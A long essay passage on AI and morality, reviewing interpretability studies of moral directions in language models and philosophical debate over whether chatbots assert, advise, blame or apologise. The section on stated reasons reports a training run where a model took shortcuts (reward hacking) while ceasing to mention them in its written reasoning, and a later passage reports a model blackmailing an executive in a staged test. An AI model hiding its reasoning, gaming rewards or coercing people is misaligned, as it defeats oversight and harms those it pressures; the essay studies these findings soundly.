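Even if a model gave good advice on a hundred versions of Ana's case, it could still be unclear what produced the advice. With open models, which anyone can download, researchers can also examine the vectors the network computes on the way to an answer. They have found a lot there related to morality, but whether these findings show a grasp of moral reasons depends heavily on how the researchers looked.

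### Directions, probes and steering

Suppose researchers suspect that one layer of a network represents harm. The simplest way to look is to collect some sentences about harm and some comparable sentences about other things, run them all through the model, average that layer's vectors for each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf{h}_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf{h}_j$$

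Here **h**ᵢ is the layer's vector for sentence *i*, *A* is the set of harm sentences and *B* is the comparison set. The result, **v**, is an arrow from the average vector for the comparison sentences to the average vector for the harm sentences. To score a new text, one multiplies each number in its vector by the matching number in **v** and adds up the products.

The woman who counted words without knowing any English could find such a direction in her table. Her rows for lying and cheating average (7.5, 5.5, 1). Subtracting the row for helping, (1, 1, 9), gives the direction (6.5, 4.5, −8). Lying scores 71 along it, cheating 60 and helping −61, so it separates wrongs from kindness, but apologising scores 56.5, nearly as much as cheating. A direction therefore shows only that two sets of texts differ in some consistent way. If the harm sentences are also longer or angrier, the direction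 will reflect those differences too.

Schramowski and co-authors reported the best-known early finding of this kind in 2022. They found a direction in BERT's sentence vectors that ran from things one should do to things one shouldn't, in roughly the order people would put them.

A linear probe is a tiny classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors. It computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

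as the probability that a text is about harm, and its training adjusts the weights **w** and the number *b* to fit labelled examples. The weights are again a direction. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is in the vectors and is easy to extract, but the model may make no use of it. A hospital's records contain enough to work out which patients were born on a Tuesday, though no doctor has ever treated anyone differently because of it.

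Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. While the model is running, researchers replace **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

and see whether its answers change, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions in Claude. (A negative α pushes the other way.) If the answers change, the direction can influence them. It may still play no part when nobody is pushing. A hard enough push in almost any direction also changes something, so a careful experiment includes random directions for comparison.

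### Moral foundations in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods except the probes to look for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were seven base models and the post-trained version of each.

The researchers began with a standard set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They had a language model write more, bringing the total to about 200 for each foundation and about 200 breaches of mere convention. To get a direction for care, they subtracted the average vector for the conventional breaches from the average for the care scenarios. The comparison is sensible because both sets describe someone misbehaving.

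They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. None of these posts had been used to make the directions. In all seven base models, the posts about each foundation scored higher on average than non-moral posts. The directions therefore carry over from invented scenarios to ordinary writing, and pretraining alone is enough to produce them. The effect of post-training varied by developer. For example, it made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen.

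The separation is modest, though. In the median base model, a random post about loyalty scored higher than a random non-moral post 56% of the time, when a useless direction would give 50%. For authority, the best-separated foundation, the figure was 61%. These results come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In a third of the smaller Llama base model's layers, non-moral posts tended to score higher than moral ones. Yu and colleagues call the models' encoding of moral concepts isomorphic to human judgement, which is much too strong for a score that ranks the posts correctly about six times in ten. However, they used only the vector for each post's last token, so the models may contain more information than this method extracts.

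The researchers also used networks called sparse autoencoders to break the vectors down into "features". These networks describe each vector with a few active features out of many thousands. Some of the features closest to the care direction were quite specific, including one that responded to graphic suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating a rabbit alive. Other features had a looser connection with morality. For example, one care feature responded to the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*, and an authority feature responded to "assistant professor".

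In the steering experiment, the models answered a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The strongest push was a fifth as long as the layer's usual vector, and it lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models the researchers checked. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing along a foundation's direction steadily raised the model's rating of that foundation, and pushing the other way lowered it. The size of the effect varied widely. The slopes in the paper imply that the strongest push raised ratings by about 0.3 points in the post-trained version of the smaller Llama and 0.5 in post-trained Mistral, but by less than 0.1 in their base versions.

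So the directions can influence answers, which a probe couldn't have shown. It is less clear how specifically moral this influence is, because the researchers picked the layer where steering worked best and compared the results with no steering, not with steering in random directions. Almost any small push has an effect roughly proportional to its size, so the steadiness of the response isn't very surprising. Another test gives better evidence. When the researchers pushed the models away from authority and towards care, answers to a different questionnaire about values moved the way psychologists would predict 76% of the time, but answers to a question about political views did so in only 4 of the 14 models.

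### What the moral directions share

A model could have a direction for every foundation and still have only one moral concept, if the directions were all nearly the same. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested for this in three small base models from the Allen Institute, with between one and seven billion parameters.

The study used six probes, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. Each was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, in which a neutral sentence matched a moral one in length, structure and topic. The cosine between the probes' directions would be close to 1 if they had learned the same thing and close to 0 if they had learned unrelated things. In the smallest model it averaged 0.26. For six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and positive or negative sentiment,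 it averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct, but they share something that the non-moral ones lack.

The moral concepts might have emotional charge in common rather than morality. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than the neutral sentences they are paired with, whereas putting a sentence in the past tense doesn't make it more upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and describes the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts.

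Thirty-two pairs are also very few for a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers. In the middle and later layers, the directions stayed fairly stable when the study redrew the pairs at random. They were less stable when it recomputed them from the published scenarios that Yu and colleagues had also started from. In the largest model, the care directions from the two sets of sentences had a cosine of only 0.19, and the authority directions 0.07. Directions for different foundations from the same set had an average cosine of about 0.41. The directions seem to depend at least as much on who wrote the sentences as on which foundation the sentences are about. Some of this must be noise, because the study used only five published scenarios per foundation.

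Moral foundations theory also predicts how the foundations should group. Care and fairness, which protect individuals, should be close together, while loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together, should form a second cluster. Neither study found this pattern. Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, care was most often paired with sanctity. That study could have given the prediction only weak support anyway, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. The mismatch is only weak evidence against the models, since the predicted grouping isn't stable across human cultures either, but it is a reason not to say that models organise morality as people do.

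Ana's case involves two considerations that conflict. Reblitz-Richardson studied how models represent such conflicts by training more probes on 300 dilemmas, each of which set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model represented this simply as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane that contains the care and authority directions. On average, the plane for a dilemma's two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for planes made from unrelated foundations.

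The paper suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, with the model representing both moral claims without having settled on a verdict. That would be an important finding, but the evidence for it is weak. The dilemmas were small stories while the other items were plain statements, and the paper concedes that this difference in style probably explains part of the rest. Probes trained on non-moral conflicts, such as a choice between a cheap flight and a quick one, might show how much of it reflects tension between options.

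### Moral judgements without moral labels

Both of these studies used texts labeled by moral foundation, so the moral categories may have come from the researchers rather than the models. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei avoided this problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* by giving four base models no labels.

They used a procedure called internal coherence maximization. It takes a large set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels a few of them true or false at random. Then it keeps adding and changing labels, mostly accepting changes that raise this score:

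$$\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

*P* is the probability that the base model assigns to label *yᵢ* for claim *xᵢ*, given the other claims and their current labels. The score is high when each label is predictable from the others, which happens when they all follow some distinction the model has already learned. The procedure also penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

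The score does not favour moral truth over any other distinction, but the labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time on 2,024 items from the Norm Bank. The same models and their chatbot versions did worse when the researchers asked them directly. On common-sense items from the ETHICS dataset, Mistral's accuracy rose from 67% to 96%. On statements about human rights like those Delphi had got wrong, the labels had an average error rate of 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chatbots asked directly.

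The models did worst on utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Mistral scored only 60%. One item compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a little brother. In the first, he giggles every time he is caught. In the second, he gets tired enough to nap without whining, which a tired older sibling might reasonably prefer.

This is decent evidence that predicting text gives a model something like a distinction between what people approve of and what they don't, and that a model can acquire it before post-training. The procedure works only for concepts that are already prominent in a model, so its success suggests that this distinction is one of them. But both datasets were public before developers trained these models, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't report checking whether the answers were in the training data. As with Delphi, predicting crowdworkers' verdicts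 well doesn't show that the reasons for those verdicts influenced the predictions.

### Text has this structure too

Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language", because they contain a structured moral geometry. A defender of the parrot objection can reply that people write about cruelty and disloyalty differently, so any system that tracks word use closely will represent the two differently. The word counter's table also had a direction for wrongdoing, though she didn't know what any of the words meant.

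Reblitz-Richardson attributes the structure found in the models to the statistics of the training text, which supports this answer. The probes also identified every moral foundation with more than 90% accuracy in the first layer of the smallest model, where the network has done little to combine the words of a sentence. We would expect this result if the probes relied mostly on individual words like "betrayed" and "filthy".

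So finding structure inside a model doesn't show that it understands morality, because a really good mimic of moral language would also need an organised set of moral concepts. The studies do count against the cruder picture of a model that stitches sentences together haphazardly, with no internal structure.

According to premise 2, the patterns in moral language leave out the reasons that make verdicts correct. So a parrot theorist who answers that text already contains the structure of moral concepts, and that models pick it up, has to say which part is still missing. A good candidate is whatever makes a fact count for or against an action. A direction for care indicates what a text is about. "Ana bandaged his leg" and "Ana stepped over him" are both about care, but a model needs something more for the man's injury to count in favour of stopping. Schramowski's direction from right to wrong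 is a little closer to this, but it too could reflect which actions people usually praise.

Researchers could look for the missing part with minimal pairs like the cut leg and the cut tyre, and with cases like the actor in stage blood, where the words wrongly suggest an injury. If a single internal state tracked injury correctly in all these cases, and the model's advice depended on it, that state would play the role functionalists require. Critics could still call it a pattern learned from text, but that would no longer be an objection to the model's moral competence.

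Nobody has shown this for the models most people use. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters, and the companies that make the strongest chatbots don't release the weights. Larger models may represent moral considerations better, or just differently.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Work on vectors may still be needed even though many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning says that Ana should stop because the man is bleeding, anyone can read it. But it explains the answer only if it led to the answer, and Simmons's results are a reason not to assume that it did.

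Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score by a shortcut its developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that recognises the test instead of solving the problem. Vincent Cheng quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), his series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

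During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model mention shortcuts less often.

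These figures come from one small run and aren't about moral advice. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its written reasoning remained worth reading. But developers have an obvious motive to put the same pressure on moral reasoning. If they penalised any reasoning that treated the cyclist as a nuisance, they might get a model that gives his injury more weight. They might instead get one that reaches its advice exactly as before but no longer writes that reasoning down, and its explanations would sound just as considerate.

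Some models may also be able to adjust their written reasoning without such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what appears in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

Besides changing the facts of a case, researchers with an open model could check a stated reason by suppressing the internal state that registers the man's injury. If the model still told Ana to stop "because he's hurt", the stated reason would seem to have no effect on its advice, although researchers would have to rule out a second state that also registers the injury.

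## Whether a model's moral statements are assertions, advice or blame

A model could respond to the cyclist's injury, explain correctly why it matters, and still not be telling Ana anything. Telling is a speech act, something people do by speaking, like promising or apologising, and it may require more than the right internal states. Suppose Ana describes the scene to a chatbot, and it replies "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong" and then "You should stop." She drives on anyway, and when she mentions it that evening, the chatbot answers "You acted badly." If a friend in the passenger seat said these things, the first would be an assertion, the second advice and the third blame. Someone who asserts something presents it as true, and others can ask her to defend it. An adviser also needs some concern for Ana's situation. A speaker can blame Ana only if he is in a position to hold her to account.

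### Words that nobody has asserted

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green uses three notions from J. L. Austin, the philosopher who began the study of speech acts. A *phatic* act is uttering words as words of a language, with some sensitivity to its grammar. Green would perform one if he said "Mbwa anabweka" in Swahili, knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. If he also knew that the sentence means the dog barks, he would perform a *locutionary* act. If he also committed himself to the claim that the dog barks, he would perform an *illocutionary* act, such as asserting or reporting. An actor's lines on stage are usually locutionary but not illocutionary acts.

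Green takes no position on whether language models can do the last two. He argues that they at least perform phatic acts, because they are sensitive to grammar, and so their words are real words with their usual meanings. Dust that settled by chance in the shape of the same sentence would contain no words. He adds that people can say something true without knowing what they are saying. In his view, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* wrongly infers from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning. Bender and Koller's earlier paper is less open to this criticism, since it allows for conventional meaning.

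A sentence that nobody has asserted can also be useful. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which are indicators rather than informants. People rely on clocks to catch trains, even though a clock doesn't tell them the time in the way a passer-by does. If a chatbot's verdicts about roadside emergencies were almost always right, Ana would be sensible to stop because of one, even if the chatbot couldn't perform Green's higher kinds of act. "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong" would then be meaningful, true and useful to her, although nobody had asserted it or vouched for it.

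### Butlin and Viebahn on sanctions

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for being able to assert. First, an entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are meant to be true or informative. Second, the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A base model fails the first requirement, since its outputs are only meant to be likely continuations of a text. Training a model to be correct, or to keep to its sources, may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still fail the second requirement.

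In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) break this second requirement into three conditions. Listeners have to keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to people's opinion of them, because human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, and if they have none, a bad reputation can't be bad for them.

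They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that it makes assertions, or that pressing the button punishes it.

The descriptive function is less secure in ethics than the argument allows. Developers can train a model to be correct about train times because they can look up the answers. For "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong" they have mostly ratings, which reward whatever people like to read. The same chatbot's outputs might therefore have the function of being true when they are about trains and of satisfying the reader when they are about right and wrong. (Expressivists would add that describing things isn't the main job of moral sentences anyway, even when people say them.)

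The condition that speakers must have interests plausibly explains why people take care over what they assert, but it is less obviously part of what assertion is. A dying man who tells a nurse where he has hidden his savings makes an assertion, even though his reputation will soon be of no use to him. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that he is still the kind of being for whom things go well or badly. But they also suggest that a system might have interests either by being conscious or by caring about something in itself or its surroundings. If a state can count as caring because of what it does, researchers can investigate the second possibility, and Sofroniew and colleagues have already found states in Claude that change which tasks it prefers. This finding falls far short of showing that a loss of credibility would be bad for Claude, but it makes the claim that chatbots have no interests less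 certain than the claim that speakers need them.

### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne think that both sides have a strong case. In favour of the view that chatbots make assertions, they point out that people use chatbots because the output is informative often enough, so informing people is plausibly part of its function. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech, such as recommending, warning and pretending. People complain when a chatbot makes up a fact but not when it makes up a short story, which suggests that they take only some outputs as statements of fact. Finally, chatbots behave a lot like people who assert things. They defend what they have said, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported.

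They list four objections to this: chatbots don't understand their words, they have no beliefs or intentions, they can't reason about what their listeners think, and the norms of assertion don't apply to them. Butlin and Viebahn's argument falls under the fourth.

Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers. A two-year-old who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is, little grasp of what her father already knows, and no reputation to protect. Williams and Bayne call what she does *proto-assertion*, because she has only some of the abilities that assertion needs, or has them only in part. They think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, although with a different mix of abilities.

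They then argue that each objection shows only that chatbots have the relevant ability in part. For understanding, they point to blind people's partial grasp of "red", and add that concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" depend less on the senses. For beliefs, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true. For intentions, they cite internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by activating or blocking the state. The evidence that models could reason about other people's thoughts was patchy in 2024, but two-year-olds also have limited ability to do this.

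Green and Jan Michel have argued that speech acts do not come in degrees, and that something either is a promise or an assertion or it isn't. That seems right about promises in court, but less so about what children say, because a child's "Zoo!" doesn't become a claim at any particular age.

Williams and Bayne's proposal is sensible but settles less than it seems to. Even if "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong" is a proto-assertion, Ana would still want to know what she may do with it. She can rely on what a toddler tells her about the zoo if the toddler has been right before, but she can't usefully complain to the toddler if the answer turns out to be wrong. The important question about a partly developed speaker is what it lacks, and a chatbot lacks nearly the opposite of what a toddler lacks. The chatbot can defend a claim at length and distinguish a warning from a joke, but it doesn't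 have the toddler's interests and lasting relationships.

### Tiehen on other minds

The objection about listeners' thoughts has a more ambitious version. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A system that learns only from correlations can't learn what causes what.
2. Understanding minds means having a causal theory, on which beliefs and desires cause actions and injuries cause pain.
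3. To assert something, a speaker must intend to cause a belief in a listener, partly through the listener's recognising that intention.
4. So a language model, which learns only from correlations, can't assert anything.

Tiehen takes the first step from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month, because droughts led people to pray and droughts there also tended to end in rain. Someone who knew only the correlation couldn't rule out that the prayers worked. Tiehen then imagines a "prayer parrot," a chatbot that a church in Murcia uses to answer prayer requests. It writes "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments, but it has no idea that anyone might hear the words and act on them.

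Tiehen claims only that models have no intentions about anybody's mind, not that they have no intentions at all. He grants that a chatbot's words keep their conventional meaning, but concludes that nobody means anything *by* them. He thinks this applies to advice and promises as well as to assertions.

The first step is the weakest. Pearl's point concerns records of which events occurred together. Training text contains much more, including statements about causes and reports of experiments in which someone changed one thing to see what happened to another. Post-training also lets a model change a program and observe the result. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and mostly wants to work out what follows from it.

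He has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding other minds. He argues that beliefs and pains are hidden in life but the words for them are visible in text, so a model can learn which words go with "pain" without inferring any hidden causes. In support, he argues that a system that really understood people would use the ability constantly, lying, pleading and threatening to get what it wanted. He grants that if models regularly lied or blackmailed people, that would be much better evidence against his view than any test score.

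To his credit, he says what would change his mind, and some of that evidence now exists. In the test by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes blackmailed an executive. Blackmail works only if the victim believes the threat and would rather comply. It is hard to describe what the model did without mentioning what it expected the executive to think, though one staged test doesn't show a habit of threatening people.

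In 2024, Reto Gubelmann objected on broader grounds, arguing that to use language is to act, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms can have them, whereas a language model is a mechanism. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) takes a similar view of ChatGPT, calling it a "library-that-talks" that can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose but has no autonomous agency.

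If only organisms can act, a model can't act however well it performs. But Gubelmann needs to explain why being alive should matter to whether "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong" is a claim. The obvious explanation is that a living thing has something at stake, and he also stressed that models have no interests of their own. In that case, his objection largely depends on the same premise as Butlin and Viebahn's.

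### Whether the company is speaking

If the chatbot isn't speaking, someone else may be speaking through it. The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed a version of this view in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thought that responsibility for a machine's words likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Green and Michel later argued that such systems speak on behalf of their engineers.

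This works well in some cases. If a police department sets up a system to send out traffic fines, the fines come from the police. If Ana copies the chatbot's sentence about the cyclist into a message to her friend, she has asserted it and staked some of her reputation on it. People who publicly assert something should do this, according to *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on an internet forum.

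In an ordinary chat, however, it is hard to identify a speaker. Nobody at the company knows about Ana, the cyclist or the flight, and no employee has endorsed whatever the chatbot might say about them. Williams and Bayne raise this problem and another that they take from Butlin and Viebahn. A person who reads out someone else's script asserts nothing herself, whereas a spokesperson who can choose her words does assert something, at least about what her employer thinks. Treating chatbots as script readers ignores how flexibly they respond, but if they are like spokespeople, they need all the abilities that the view was supposed to let them do without.

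Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, raises a different objection. A responsibility gap is a situation in which people would normally hold someone responsible but nobody fits the role. The usual examples are accidents with self-driving cars. Löhr argues that conversation creates its own gaps because speakers have obligations to particular people. If a friend tells Ana that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, he owes an apology or an excuse to her, not to the rest of the town.

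He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's assistant, that learns its owner's habits over a year. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, and Alexa was only passing on the order. But suppose the owner asks for the oven to come on at six and comes home to cold food. He complains to Amazon, whose technician finds nothing wrong. The device works as advertised, and the manual said it would make mistakes while learning. It was Alexa, not Amazon, that told the owner dinner would be ready, and Alexa can't owe anyone anything.

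Löhr concludes that we must either broaden the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or say that they never really speak. He prefers the first option. He thinks the second leaves us with no words for what chatbots do.

The second option isn't as bad as Löhr suggests. Green's phatic acts, Almotahari's indicators and Williams and Bayne's proto-assertions are all ways of describing what a chatbot does without crediting it with a full assertion. Löhr is also rather generous to Amazon. A company that sells an assistant knowing that its mistakes will sometimes ruin a customer's dinner could reasonably owe that customer something, and a law could require this whether or not philosophers count the assistant's output as assertion.

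He is right that paying compensation is different from answering for what was said. Suppose the chatbot had misread Ana's message and told her to drive on, and the cyclist lost his leg. A court might make the company pay. Ana would bear some responsibility, since she could see the man. But if she asked the company's staff how they could have told her to drive on, none of them could answer for it, because none of them had said it.

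### Taking moral advice from a chatbot

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with settling moral questions by simply believing what one is told, as Ana does when she asks a passer-by for the time. Like Hills's student who is told that plagiarism is wrong, someone who defers may gain a true belief, and perhaps knowledge, without any understanding.

Others see much less of a problem. Sliwa pointed out in 2012 that people regularly ask for moral advice, often for good reasons. Someone who suspects that her own judgement is biased may do better to trust a friend's. Ana is late and dreads her friend's anger, so she has some reason to distrust the thought that the cyclist will probably be fine.

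Both sides could agree on how Ana should treat "You should stop." If she stops just because the chatbot told her to, the man gets help, which matters far more than whether she understood why. It would be worrying only if she checked her phone before every decision and never learned why an injury is a reason to stop. She would then also have no way to notice when the chatbot was wrong.

The chatbot may instead write, "You should stop, because he's bleeding and there's nobody else on the road." Ana can look at the man and the road, see for herself that this is a good reason, and no longer have to take anyone's word for it. The reason would be just as good if she had found it in a novel, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the chatbot can assert, advise or understand. Giving reasons is therefore the safest way for a chatbot to be useful in ethics, but only when the listener can check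 them. If a reason depends on facts Ana can't see or a judgement she can't make, she is deferring to the chatbot again.

Good advisers usually also care whether the advice is right for the person who gets it. Almotahari uses this kind of care to argue that chatbots can't make assertions. People normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker considers the listener's aims and tries to get things right for her, an attitude he calls *discursive respect*. Someone who receives this respect in a joint activity has a duty to return it, because taking without giving back would be a kind of freeloading. If chatbots had this respect for us, we would owe them the same. Almotahari maintains that we don't, and concludes that chatbots lack discursive respect and so can't cooperate or assert.

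The argument is ingenious but unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. A person who thinks a chatbot might really be trying to get things right for Ana will also think she might owe it a little consideration in return. The description of cooperation is more useful. It suggests asking whether the chatbot would still have said "You should stop" if Ana's aims or circumstances had been different, which has nothing to do with consciousness. A chatbot trained to keep people chatting might sound very concerned but give the same advice regardless.

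People like the advice. In the modified Moral Turing Test, Aharoni and co-authors had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations and rated them as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. When the researchers then asked which evaluations came from a computer, the participants guessed right well above chance. In 2025, Dillion and co-authors compared GPT-4o with "The Ethicist", an advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

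These results measure readers' opinions of the advice. A rating of "correct" shows that the advice seemed correct to people who may have known no more about the problem than the letter writer. Post-training also rewards chatbots for pleasing raters, so it should produce high ratings whether or not the model responds to moral reasons. Appiah has had no comparable training, and he is also trying to write an enjoyable Sunday column.

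A rating of one answer also can't show whether GPT-4o's advice depended on the right facts. Showing that would take something like the test with the cut leg and the cut tyre. The studies do show that many people will be inclined to trust a chatbot on moral questions. Readers who already find the advice thoughtful have less reason to check it, so it is more important to know whether they should trust it.

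### Who may blame Ana

"You acted badly" could be a simple verdict on what Ana did, in which case it raises the same questions as "Leaving the cyclist would be wrong." But blame usually involves more. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes "reactive attitudes" such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show each other. The cyclist resents Ana because she saw him and didn't care enough to stop, and he would stop resenting her if he learned that she had been driving a dying child to hospital. Someone who blames Ana in this way expects her to explain herself or apologise.

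Not everyone is in a position to blame Ana. If her friend kept texting her to hurry up and ignore whatever was in the road, he can hardly reproach her that evening for leaving a cyclist there. A neighbour who drove past the same cyclist ten minutes earlier can't either. Philosophers say that such people lack the *standing* to blame. "You acted badly" is just as true when the neighbour says it, but Ana can admit that and still object that he is in no position to criticise her.

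A chatbot isn't a hypocrite like the neighbour, since it has never driven past anyone, but that is partly because nobody expects it to stop for cyclists. On one natural view of standing, people may hold others to a standard only if others may hold them to it too. If that view is right, a chatbot can blame Ana only if it can also be blamed.

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which language models lack. An agent with this capacity has thoughts that mean something to it and can recognise its actions as its own. A person who deceives someone must answer for it because she has committed herself to a course of action, which she has not done if she hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Someone who means to keep a promise can also see later that she has failed to keep it. Keshet compares a model's output to a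 thermometer reading, which can be wrong without the thermometer having made a mistake. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

Parts of Keshet's argument are weak. He writes that developers don't use sampling, the random choice of each next token, during training. This is true of pretraining, but in much of post-training the model samples whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. He replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but this is an objection to behaviourism. He also assumes that a system governed by statistical correlations can't be responding to reasons, which much of the research on models' answers and internal states is meant to test.

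His better point, which resembles Leighton's, is that models don't treat their statements as binding. If a person condemned Ana in one conversation and defended her in the next, people would soon stop taking their opinion of her seriously. If a chatbot can do this freely, that is a good reason to deny it the standing to blame anyone. It is a weaker reason to deny that its answers respond to the facts, since the chatbot might weigh the injury properly each time without being bound by the result.

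### Chatbot apologies

People accept blame by apologising, and chatbots apologise often. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that its wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this must be and that it valued their trust. It then asked what the question had been about.

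Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of what the weightiest apologies contain. A person who apologises this way gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, names the principle she broke, regrets what she did, commits to not doing it again, and feels appropriate emotions such as guilt and sympathy. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold meets almost none of these conditions. Magnus and colleagues think that Copilot's apology does no better, although it uses more words.

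Magnus and colleagues give two main reasons why a chatbot can't really apologise, even if it can assert things. The first is that an apology has to be about oneself. Someone who hears "I am angry" learns that the speaker is angry, not that she is angry herself. A chatbot has learned "I'm sorry" from millions of other people's apologies, and Magnus and colleagues doubt that it has any beliefs about itself for the words to express. The second reason is that an apology repairs a relationship, which requires two parties who can hold each other responsible and change how they behave. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user complains, whether or not it did anything wrong, is at best placating the user, and doing better next time doesn't show that it had a change of heart.

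Magnus and colleagues also consider whether pretence would help. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that this works for assertions. Pretending that there is a hunter in the sky helps people find a star near Orion's belt, even though they don't believe in the hunter. Similarly, a user might pretend that a chatbot is telling her about the cyclist's injury and learn something true about injuries. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry only adds to the story about it and teaches her nothing about the world.

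They allow one exception, which is a chatbot that apologises more fully for worse mistakes and declines to apologise when it has made none. Its apologies would at least carry information about what had gone wrong. Current models could probably be much better at this than Copilot was in 2024. Even so, the apology would be an indicator, like the clock.

The same reasoning applies to "You acted badly." If the chatbot's verdicts are reliable, Ana learns from this sentence that she probably did wrong, and she may be right to feel guilty when she reads it. Pretending that the chatbot resents what she did teaches her nothing. Her guilt would be a response to having left a man bleeding by the road, not to the chatbot's blame, and if she goes back to apologise, it should be to him.
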